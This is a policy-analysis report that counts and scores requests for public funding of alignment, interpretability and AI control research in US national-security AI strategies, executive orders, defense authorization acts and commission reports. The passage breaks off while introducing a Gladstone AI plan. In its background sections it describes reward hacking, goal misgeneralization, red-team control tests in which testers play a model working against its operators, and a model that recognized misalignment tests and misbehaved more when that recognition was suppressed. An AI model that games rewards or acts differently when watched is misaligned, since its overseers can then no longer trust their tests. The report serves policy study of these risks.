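# Public funding for alignment and interpretability research in national-security AI strategy documents

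## Alignment research, strategy documents and the route from advice to money

Governments, official commissions and research institutes publish strategies and reports on how a state should prepare for powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the advice concerns computer chips, skilled staff, security and testing. Some of it concerns research, including research into why an AI model behaves as it does and how the people in charge of it can make it do what they intend. Do these documents recommend that governments pay for that work, and how specific are the recommendations?

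National-security AI strategy documents may rarely include requests for public funding of alignment and interpretability research, and those requests may be vaguer than the ones for government AI staff or for protecting models against theft. Testing this requires counting the requests, after defining which research and documents to include and what makes a request precise.

The argument for public money starts from a gap in private spending. *Off Target* (2026) is a working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It grants that AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models trustworthy, but argues that companies fighting for market share will struggle to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to problems that may only arise later. Outsiders cannot easily tell how large the shortfall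 is, and CNAS concedes that alignment science offers few reliable signals of whether present efforts suffice. DARPA, the US military's research agency, makes a narrower case in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university applicants. It argues that private industry underfunds problems peculiar to national security because they bring no quick commercial return.

### The research areas in one example

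Suppose an army uses an AI agent, a model that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to resupply its front-line units. Commanders want fuel and ammunition to reach the units that need them most, but during training the developers rewarded the agent for every delivery the supply database recorded as complete.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the objectives its developers and operators intend. The resupply agent is misaligned if it has learned to maximize recorded deliveries, for example by sending many small loads down safe roads while a unit under fire runs short. CNAS describes two ways this can happen. In reward hacking, the system exploits a flaw in the reward. A robotic arm trained on the judgments of people watching through a camera learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In goal misgeneralization, the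 reward may be right, but the training conditions are too uniform. An agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course learned to go right, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin. Greater capability improves a clumsy planner, but it does not cure either of these faults and may only make a misaligned agent better at pursuing the wrong objective.

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior, often by studying its internal workings. Engineers cannot read a neural network's rules in its code, because the network learns its behavior from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numerical parameters. Researchers studying the resupply agent might look for an internal signal that tracks recorded deliveries, suppress it, and see whether the planned routes change. If the routes change, the signal helps cause the decision. DARPA wants such causal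 evidence because many current methods show only a correlation between a feature and the output. It also counts methods that need no access to a model's internals as interpretability research. One example is tracing a late failure back through a long series of interactions.

AI control means keeping a system's behavior within set bounds. The army could bar the agent from the command network, require an officer's approval before it diverts ammunition, and run a monitor that pauses it when its orders look wrong. These measures don't change the agent's learned objective. Some researchers reserve the word "control" for measures that hold even if the system is misaligned, and CNAS recommends tests based on that assumption. In these tests, a red team of testers acts as a model working against its operators and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards miss.

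Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks or manipulates it. An enemy might plant false reports of blocked roads or add corrupted examples to an AI agent's training data. An agent can have the right objective and still be fooled by such attacks. Funding for robustness does not by itself produce alignment, because a misaligned agent can also be very hard to fool.

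Evaluation means testing a model's abilities or behavior. Officers could run the agent through a simulated campaign and count the units that ran out of fuel. From the count they could tell that something had gone wrong, but seldom why, and it could mislead them if the agent behaved better under test than in the field. On some misalignment tests, according to CNAS, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave signs of recognizing a possible test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often. Anthropic could not have run that experiment without research into the model's internals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a later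 case in which the testing organization Apollo Research concluded that its own evaluations of a Claude model could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

Defense documents also often use the term "assurance" for evidence that a system is dependable enough for a particular use. An assurance case for the resupply agent could draw on all five areas.

Sources define "alignment" and "control" differently. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably execute human intent, and includes under it the problems of badly specified and wrongly learned goals, which CNAS treats as misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines control in its glossary as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. The Pentagon's lexicon, which CNAS quotes, ties alignment to whether models represent human preferences or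 values. A search for the word "alignment" alone would miss much of DARPA's work on it, so a fair count has to go by the work each passage describes.

### Kinds of document and their force

An official strategy, such as America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, sets out what a government's executive branch intends to do. A president can direct federal agencies to follow such a plan, but issuing it does not provide any money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, explains that even an executive order does not by itself count as authority for spending under House rules.

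When a statute gives an agency a duty, the duty remains even if Congress later fails to provide enough money to carry it out. In defense, the main recurring statute is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. The act for fiscal year 2025 was the 64th consecutive NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

Congress also sets up temporary commissions to advise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) defines them as bodies that report to Congress and have some or all of their members appointed by members of Congress. A commission may recommend legislation or executive action, but neither Congress nor the executive branch has to follow its recommendations. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021, was one such commission.

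A think-tank report has no public authority. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so its papers express only their authors' views. A policy memo is usually shorter and narrower; it makes one proposal and names the officials who would have to act on it. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, written by a fellow of a policy program, argues for federal investment in interpretability and sets out the budget steps that would have to follow.

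This difference in force complicates comparison. One vague sentence in a presidential strategy may direct more money than a carefully costed memo, so a precision score means little unless the document type is listed with it.

### From recommendation to award

Four US bodies matter most for turning advice into funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research, much of it at universities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI under its newer name), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and works with companies on voluntary standards.

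A recommendation first needs support from officials. The Federation of American Scientists memo sets out the steps for interpretability. The National Science and Technology Council would name it as a priority in the national AI research plan. The Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, would tell agencies to plan their spending accordingly, and DARPA and NSF would include it in their budget requests. The proposal can fail at any of these steps without a public decision if an official leaves it off a list or an agency prefers another topic.

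Authorization is the law that gives an agency power to act. It may name a sum, but it provides no money. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2025 NDAA, for example, authorized $883.7 billion but provided none of it. Saturno notes that a broad grant of authority can be enough, so an agency with a general research mission may need no new law to start an interpretability program. Supporters who do want a law for defense research will probably look to the NDAA. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings on the president's budget, then draft separate bills and amend them in subcommittee and full committee. Each chamber debates its own bill, negotiators reconcile the two, and both chambers must approve the same text. A provision can be dropped at any stage. The House committee has also often required members who want to raise spending on one item to find an offsetting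 cut elsewhere.

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money from the Treasury, usually for a fixed period. Congress may appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing, even where the authorizing law sets a minimum. Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), but the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion, the Senate appropriations committee proposed $9.0 billion and its House counterpart proposed $7.0 billion. Money can also be canceled after Congress appropriates it. For 2025, Congress gave NSF $234 million in emergency funding for research equipment and facilities, and President Trump canceled it after deciding that the need was not an emergency. When Congress has not finished its regular bills, it can pass a continuing resolution, which supplies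 temporary funding. The one passed in November 2025 funded NSF at the previous year's level and only until the end of January, which made it hard to start new work.

Appropriations also tend to come in large accounts, and agencies partly decide how to divide the money among topics. NSF's 2026 request included $655.2 million for AI, slightly more than in 2024, although the agency's total budget would have fallen by more than half. A larger AI budget does not necessarily fund more interpretability research.

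In a solicitation, the agency invites researchers to compete for the money and defines what they may propose. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* describes this process for AI Forge, a DARPA program that grew out of the Action Plan. Universities answer a request for information, their answers inform a call for abstracts, and a pitch day follows. Even when a recommendation about alignment reaches this stage, officials may write the call around a related need, such as defense against hackers. Reviewers then choose among the proposals, and the agency awards grants or contracts. Researchers receive no money before the award, and weak applications or an appropriation that expires too soon can still prevent one.

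### The specificity scale

A more specific recommendation leaves fewer of these decisions to others. The specificity scale runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for naming an agency, a sum, an instrument, a deadline and a concrete task. Two invented recommendations show how it works.

Recommendation A: *The National Science Foundation should strengthen its support for research on interpretable and controllable AI.*

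Recommendation B: *By September 30, 2028, DARPA should award $40 million in grants to university teams to develop a method that detects, from a model's internal workings, whether a logistics agent is pursuing recorded or actual deliveries.*

| Element | What earns the point | What does not | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | A named body that should pay for or run the work | "The government" | 1 | 1 |
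| Sum | An amount, or a share of a budget | "Substantial funding" | 0 | 1 |
| Instrument | Grants, a prize, a contract, a dedicated program | "Support", "invest" | 0 | 1 |
| Deadline | A date, a fiscal year, a number of days | "Urgently" | 0 | 1 |
| Concrete task | Something researchers should build or find out | The name of a field | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 | 5 |

A document scores 0 if it calls for the government to invest in alignment research but gives no details. Documents that make no such call get no score, which distinguishes them from documents that make a vague one.

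The elements follow ordinary advice on drafting. A course outline from the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), which audits federal programs for Congress, covers how to make recommendations specific, feasible and measurable and address them to a party able to act. Researchers have also graded AI policy documents by their precision. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses scores of 1 to 3 from a project covering more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts. In that project, good coverage of a topic requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. That method favors longer passages, while counting elements also credits short, exact requests.

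Counting points also has faults. Some of the five points are easier to earn than others, since naming DARPA is easy but naming a sum invites argument over the amount. A precise request for $1 million scores higher than a vague request for a large national program. The score measures how a request is worded and cannot predict whether it will be funded.

### What counts as a request for research money

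A research-funding recommendation is a passage that recommends government funding for alignment, interpretability or control research. Recommendations for testing, standards and procurement requirements (conditions on what agencies buy) go into separate records. For example, CNAS's advice that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers counts as procurement, and its red-team exercises count as testing. A recommendation for robustness research alone is also excluded, because a system can resist every attacker and still pursue the wrong objective. A passage that recommends both testing and qualifying research goes into both records.

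NIST's official description of CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes collaborative research among the center's purposes, but the duties it lists are mostly evaluations, guidelines and standards. A larger budget for the center therefore counts as money for testing unless some of it is set aside for explaining or changing how models behave.

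*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, provides a precedent for the separation. It has one criterion for dedicated government funding of safety research and another for an official method of assessing risk. Each classification should also rest on a passage that others can check. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), a comparison of government strategies, records each code in a spreadsheet beside the supporting text from the strategy.

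Research on evaluation is the hardest to classify. DARPA includes the design of tests that capable agents cannot game in its AI control research, and the Singapore contributors list such tests among their research priorities. The coding rule still counts a request for new testing methods as evaluation, because such methods measure a model without changing or explaining it. This strict reading lowers the number of research requests and so favors the claim that they are rare. The testing requests are recorded separately, so a reader who prefers a looser rule can add them back and check whether the claim still holds.

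## What US government strategies and defense laws ask for

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued on July 23, 2025, has a separate heading for this research, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The official web page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists it among 15 headings on innovation, between one on the basic science of AI and one on evaluations. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the text below the heading.

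The White House reasons that engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. This makes it hard to predict how any particular system will behave, and therefore hard to use advanced AI in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. Research breakthroughs would let the United States use it more fully in those settings. The White House is concerned here with making AI usable, and it does not mention systems that pursue the wrong objective. An officer persuaded by this argument would want to know why an AI resupply agent changed its routes without warning, but would have less reason to look inside an agent that seemed dependable because the database recorded every delivery as complete.

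The first of three recommended actions is to launch a technology development program, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness. The second is to prioritize fundamental advances in the same fields in the forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. The third is a hackathon initiative in which the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, would recruit people from universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws.

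None of the three specifies a funding amount or a date. The White House also did not say how DARPA should divide its program among the three fields, so DARPA could spend most of the money on robustness and still do what the Plan recommends.

The DARPA action scores 2 on the specificity scale, with one point for naming an agency and one for a dedicated program. It gets no point for a concrete task because "interpretability" and "control systems" are names of fields. The second action scores 0 because it doesn't name anyone who should fund or run the work. The hackathon goes into the testing record.

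A score of 2 is not unusually vague for the Plan. An action on manufacturing technology also scores 2, even though it lists four agencies and seven funding routes, from small-business research programs to the Defense Production Act, because the scale gives only one point for instruments, however many there are. An action on automated laboratories scores 2 for naming agencies and a definite thing to build. The action on new paradigms that would advance AI's capabilities scores 0. None of the five actions under the heading on evaluations includes a sum, and the nearest thing to a deadline is that CAISI should convene meetings at least twice a year. The missing sums therefore probably reflect how the White House wrote the Plan more than any reluctance about interpretability.

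The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a later program for AI in science, describes the Action Plan as containing nearly a hundred federal actions. Only two of them, about 2 percent, qualify as research requests.

Two other passages in the Plan would help this research indirectly. The White House defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also recommends partnerships with technology companies to give researchers more computing power and better access to models. University interpretability researchers need all of these things, but so do researchers trying to make models faster, and the Plan sets nothing aside for interpretability. The count therefore excludes both passages.

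Outside readers disagreed about how much of a commitment the heading was. The advocacy group ARI described it as a call for major investment, which fits the heading's first word, "Invest", better than the actions listed under it. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of expert comments on the Plan, Caleb Withers welcomed it more cautiously, as a sign that national-security agencies would tell the market they wanted interpretable and controllable systems. His colleague Ruby Scanlon, commenting on the neighboring heading about basic research, wrote that it was important to watch whether funding levels followed.

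### From the Action Plan to budget guidance

In September 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities. Its key areas for AI, quoted in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025), include interpretability, controllability and steerability as one item and adversarial robustness, resilience and security as another.

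The Federation of American Scientists memo had identified guidance of this kind as a necessary step toward funding. An agency head can now cite the budget office's memo to support an interpretability program, but could also cite it to fund new AI architectures or more data-efficient methods, which are on the same list. The priorities also include quantum science, nuclear energy, biotechnology and space exploration. The passage that Axios quotes includes no sum, deadline or assigned agency, and it scores 0.

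The new edition of the Strategic Plan does not seem to have been published. CNAS (2025) wrote in June 2025 that the administration was developing it, and urged federal agencies to fund high-risk projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. A month later, the Action Plan still called the edition "forthcoming". The most recent published edition appears to be the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), released in May 2023 under President Biden. President Trump's main directive on AI in national security, from June 2026, sets research priorities without mentioning a newer edition. If the new edition is still unpublished, the Action Plan's second research action has had no effect of its own, although the September memo gives agencies similar guidance.

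The new edition might not settle much anyway. Under the Action Plan, it will also prioritize research on AI's capabilities, and an agency choosing between two priorities needs to know how much funding each should get.

Officials have not stressed the subject when summarizing the Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, Kratsios told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that the Plan's priorities were removing obstacles to innovation, achieving energy dominance and exporting American technology. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a three-item summary leaves out most of a hundred actions. DARPA held a workshop for AI Forge that same month, and its report on the program quotes the first research action in full.

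### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials a six-page memorandum containing the AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Hegseth wants the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026) and intends to pay for this with existing program funds, money Congress provided in the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a budget reserve.

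He directs the money to seven "pace-setting projects" and promises substantial further investment in computing power. One project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Others cover simulation, intelligence and office work. Each project has a single leader and reports monthly, and each had six months to give its users a first demonstration.

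The sentence that drew the most attention appears under the label "Speed Wins", where Hegseth tells his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define alignment. He may have meant imperfect agreement among offices, since the surrounding lines are about adoption rates and cycle times, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another. Legal and policy commentators have read the sentence as being about tolerating risk from AI. If they are right, Hegseth acknowledges that misaligned systems are dangerous and accepts that risk. He could still fund research to reduce it, but nothing in the public text does so.

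A keyword search would be misleading here. "Alignment" appears in a sentence about accepting less of it, and "interpretable" appears in the description of Project Grant, which is about deterring adversaries and is meant to produce "interpretable results". Neither passage is about research on models.

The strategy has a classified annex, which could include such work. The public text doesn't mention DARPA, which is part of the department and was preparing AI Forge at the time. The document is therefore poor evidence of what the department spends on alignment, but better evidence of what Hegseth wanted his senior officials to work on.

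Hegseth also gives testing little protection. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes that a primary criterion for buying them. The only model tests he orders are benchmarks for "objectivity", due in 90 days, to screen out models with what he calls ideological tuning.

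### The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI, in October 2024. Trump signed a replacement on June 5, 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, so no research request in either still binds an agency. Trump says previous administrations imposed undue bureaucracy, slowed the adoption of AI and left the government dependent on single vendors.

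The replacement still contains the clearest instruction on alignment research in any of these executive documents, though the word "alignment" does not appear in it. Section 5(d) orders agencies to prioritize research and development on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is very close to the ordinary meaning of alignment, and the reference to internal behavior also covers interpretability. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which includes much of AI control.

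This instruction scores 0 on the specificity scale. It is addressed to "agencies" in general, has no sum, instrument or deadline, and lists four qualities rather than tasks that a researcher could finish. The neighboring paragraphs are more specific. They gave the intelligence chiefs and the Secretary of War 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and, with the director of the National Security Agency, to write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance. Nobody has to report on the research by any date, and the whole memorandum applies only so far as Congress provides the money.

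Even so, an official who wants to start a steerability program has better authority to do so than before June. But an agency could comply by relabeling reliability work it already funds, and without a specified sum or a required report, outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from new work.

In a second passage, which may matter as much in practice, Trump requires that all AI the national-security agencies adopt be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This is a condition on purchases, so it belongs in the procurement record. If the agencies enforce it, vendors will have a commercial reason to do some of the research themselves. The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That requirement concerns control over suppliers, a current issue since the Pentagon's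 dispute with Anthropic, and does not make models easier to steer.

### The executive orders of June and September 2026

On June 2, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to Fudan University, it sets up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a machine-generated summary, also lists a priority for AI-enabled cyber defense, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, and classified benchmarks for AI models. None of these counts as a research request, because the framework and benchmarks are testing measures and the others are security measures.

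On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that he signed it hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about the risks of AI, and that federal agencies must use the new term in all official communications. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition. Neither the new name nor the definition funds research, but anyone counting requests for research in later documents will have to search for "SI" as well as "AI".

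The executive branch thus made four requests between July 2025 and June 2026 that qualify as research-funding recommendations:

| Request | Agency | Sum | Instrument | Deadline | Concrete task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025: program led by DARPA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Action Plan, July 2025: priority in the Strategic Plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research priorities memo, September 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
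| NSPM-11, June 2026: research on steerability and controllability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the DARPA action names someone to do the work, and only that action became a program. A single case cannot show that the wording led to the program, since DARPA might have taken up the subject anyway.

### The defense authorization act for 2026

Since late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation through the annual defense bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 and is 1,259 pages long. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) counts nearly three times as many AI measures in it as in the previous act. Four of its sections relate most closely to public funding for alignment and interpretability research.

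Of these provisions, Section 224, on AI institutes, is the one that concerns research. It counts as a request for alignment research only to the extent that the institutes study alignment, interpretability or control, since they could just as easily work on recognizing targets or forecasting supplies. Commentators on AI safety have paid it little attention. Kraus does not mention it in his survey of the act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, do not include it among the five provisions they consider most important for government oversight of AI.

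Section 1533 requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. A system is "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems still in research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful of users. They also doubt that a framework due a year and a half after the law passed can keep up with companies that release new models many times a year.

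Alignment research faces a further difficulty. Assessors who find that a model behaves erratically can advise against using it, but the team's duties, as Basumallik and colleagues list them, do not include paying anyone to find the cause.

Section 6603 is also about testing. According to Kraus, it directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. A neighboring section requires each agency to track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI systems, which might reveal problems worth studying.

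Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act does not define AGI; Kraus describes it as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. The committee must forecast the technology, assess adversaries' progress, and propose a policy on risk along with "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that keep people in charge of decisions. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

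Those guardrails are the part of the committee's duties closest to alignment. Finding out which technical guardrails work on an advanced model would take research, but Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and expect its busy members to be tempted to delegate the work. The department had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether it had done so. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the plans, and the topics he suggested were about competition with China.

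The committee's report could still recommend an alignment research program to the armed services committees that draft the next defense act, and specify a sum and an agency. The committee continues until the end of 2027, eleven months after the report, and could press for that money in the meantime.

The provisions on testing and deliberation are worded much more specifically than the executive branch's research requests. Sections 1533 and 1535 each name the responsible officials, set dates and define a product, and would earn three points if the scale applied to them. Neither would earn the point for a sum, at least as these commentators describe them. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress did authorize $150 million a year for two years for the Treasury to review American investment in sensitive technologies abroad, about nine times what the department had requested for a similar program in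 2024, according to Kraus.

Requirements in a statute are also harder to waive than those in a strategy. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot cancel the assessments under section 1533, though it could affect how thorough they are. Kraus expects that the framework may put less emphasis on safety than its text suggests, because the department's leaders tolerate more risk than Congress did when it wrote the section.

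DARPA can fund alignment research under its general mission, without a dedicated section in the act. Such a section would add a duty that remains even if the department's leaders change their priorities.

### The bills for 2027

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version of the next act on June 4, 2026. One of its subcommittees had proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and the committee's list of provisions includes both. Incident reporting falls under testing, and rapid deployment falls under adoption. Incident reports could be valuable to researchers because records of how deployed systems fail are hard to get in a laboratory, but the money to study them would have to come from somewhere else.

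Basumallik and colleagues compared the House and Senate drafts in July. Besides incident reporting, they found provisions on using AI agents at scale, competition among AI suppliers and adversaries' AI. The most detailed provisions were about autonomous weapons. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commander who authorizes, supervises and can end each use of force. The Senate draft prescribes much more of the policy itself. These rules cover people's responsibilities, and a commander can be fully accountable for a weapon whose behavior nobody can explain. None of the provisions they compared funds research on alignment, interpretability or control.

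The drafts might still change, and the act was probably unfinished at the start of December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page covers the bill, H.R. 8800, only through debate and amendments on the House floor, and lists no text negotiated with the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate bill that would provide the money, still cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

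That spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft dated November 15, 2026, for the committee's use before it votes. It would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in a fiscal year that had begun six weeks earlier.

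## What general national-security reports on advanced AI ask for

In its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and development, and called the sum a "modest down payment" on future breakthroughs. Congress created the 15-member advisory commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The members approved the 756-page report in March 2021, according to VentureBeat.

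### Research budgets and the case from reliability

According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the commission wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025. The commission also wanted civilian agencies to double their research spending every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

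The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was interested in how AI systems behave mainly because it worried about adoption. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, warns that if systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The commission had in mind the systems of the time, which mostly recognized and classified things. These raised false alarms, missed things they should have detected, failed in unfamiliar conditions and were open to attack. The chapter's summary does not mention a capable system that pursues the wrong objective.

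The commissioners' remedy still included more federal research money for AI security and robustness. They added that these investments "should also advance the interpretability and explainability of AI systems", so that users can tell whether a system is operating as intended. This qualifies as a research-funding recommendation, but it scores 0 on the specificity scale because the commissioners named two fields and no agency, sum, instrument or deadline. They also treated interpretability as secondary, something that robustness money should support along the way. Their engineering advice to agencies included building systems that monitor their own components and contain failures, which is AI control in practice, but they did not ask anyone to fund research on it.

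A second request appears in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's detailed plan for the civilian budget. The plan lists eleven research areas that matter for security and growth but might not attract much private money. Under testing and evaluation, it includes "improved methods to explore, predict, and control individual AI system behavior", so that several systems working together do not produce unexpected harm. The passage belongs in both the testing and research records. It barely earns one point, for a concrete task.

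The $32 billion in the surrounding budget covers all eleven areas, including better machine vision and progress toward "more general AI", so the agencies, sums and dates listed there are not specific to this passage. The White House science office was supposed to set priorities among agencies, but the commissioners did not tell it how much any area should get.

They were much more exact elsewhere in the same plan, where they asked Congress to give the National Science Foundation $200 million a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 to fund 30 more AI research institutes. That request would score 4, missing only the point for a concrete task. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix that lists what the recommendations would cost, also includes funding for DARPA, with $60 million to $80 million a year for authenticating media and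 countering disinformation and $20 million for research on AI-enabled cyber defense.

The table has no line for interpretability or for methods of controlling AI behavior. The chapter on justified confidence has a single entry, $21.5 million a year for officials in charge of responsible AI and their support staff. The table includes items as small as $1 million, for the State Department to track public opinion, so the research was not left out for being too small. The commissioners may have assumed that the two large research budgets would cover it. If so, they left the funding decision to agencies that had ten other priorities.

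The government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, roughly a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had wanted for that year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Alignment and interpretability research was supposed to get an unspecified share of the new money, so it has nothing to claim when that money doesn't arrive.

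In June 2026, after the target's deadline had passed, a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, called $32 billion a year "a worthy goal". Its members included executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two senators and two representatives served as honorary co-chairs. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) also repeats the earlier commission's argument about adoption. Without trust in AI systems, adoption could stall however capable the systems are, and a serious safety failure could set the industry back by years.

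The Atlantic Council commission concluded from this argument that the government should allocate research funds to "advancing the science of AI evaluation" and to new ways of assuring that models perform, especially for uses such as national security. Under the coding rule, this counts as testing. Even if it were counted as interpretability research, because assurance can draw on interpretability, it would score 0, since the commission did not say which agency should pay, how much or by when.

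The Atlantic Council commission mentions interpretability in its chapter on innovation, in an argument about computing power. University researchers with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. The commission lists interpretability among the fields that lack an immediate commercial payoff and suffer from this shortage. It wants better funding for the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing time and data. A task force set up by Congress had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the program has been getting about $30 million a year, or about 7 percent of the recommended annual rate. This report leaves both this request and the similar passage in the Action Plan out of its count because neither reserves any computing time for interpretability.

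The commission described its recommendations as directional rather than prescriptive, so the lack of detail was deliberate. Earlier bodies had already worked out the large sums in the innovation chapter, but the commission had no comparable figure for interpretability to draw on.

### Loss of control as a catastrophic risk

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) takes a much darker view. Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risk, prepared the plan for review by the State Department, but it does not represent the department's views. The plan took thirteen months to write and draws on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organizations.

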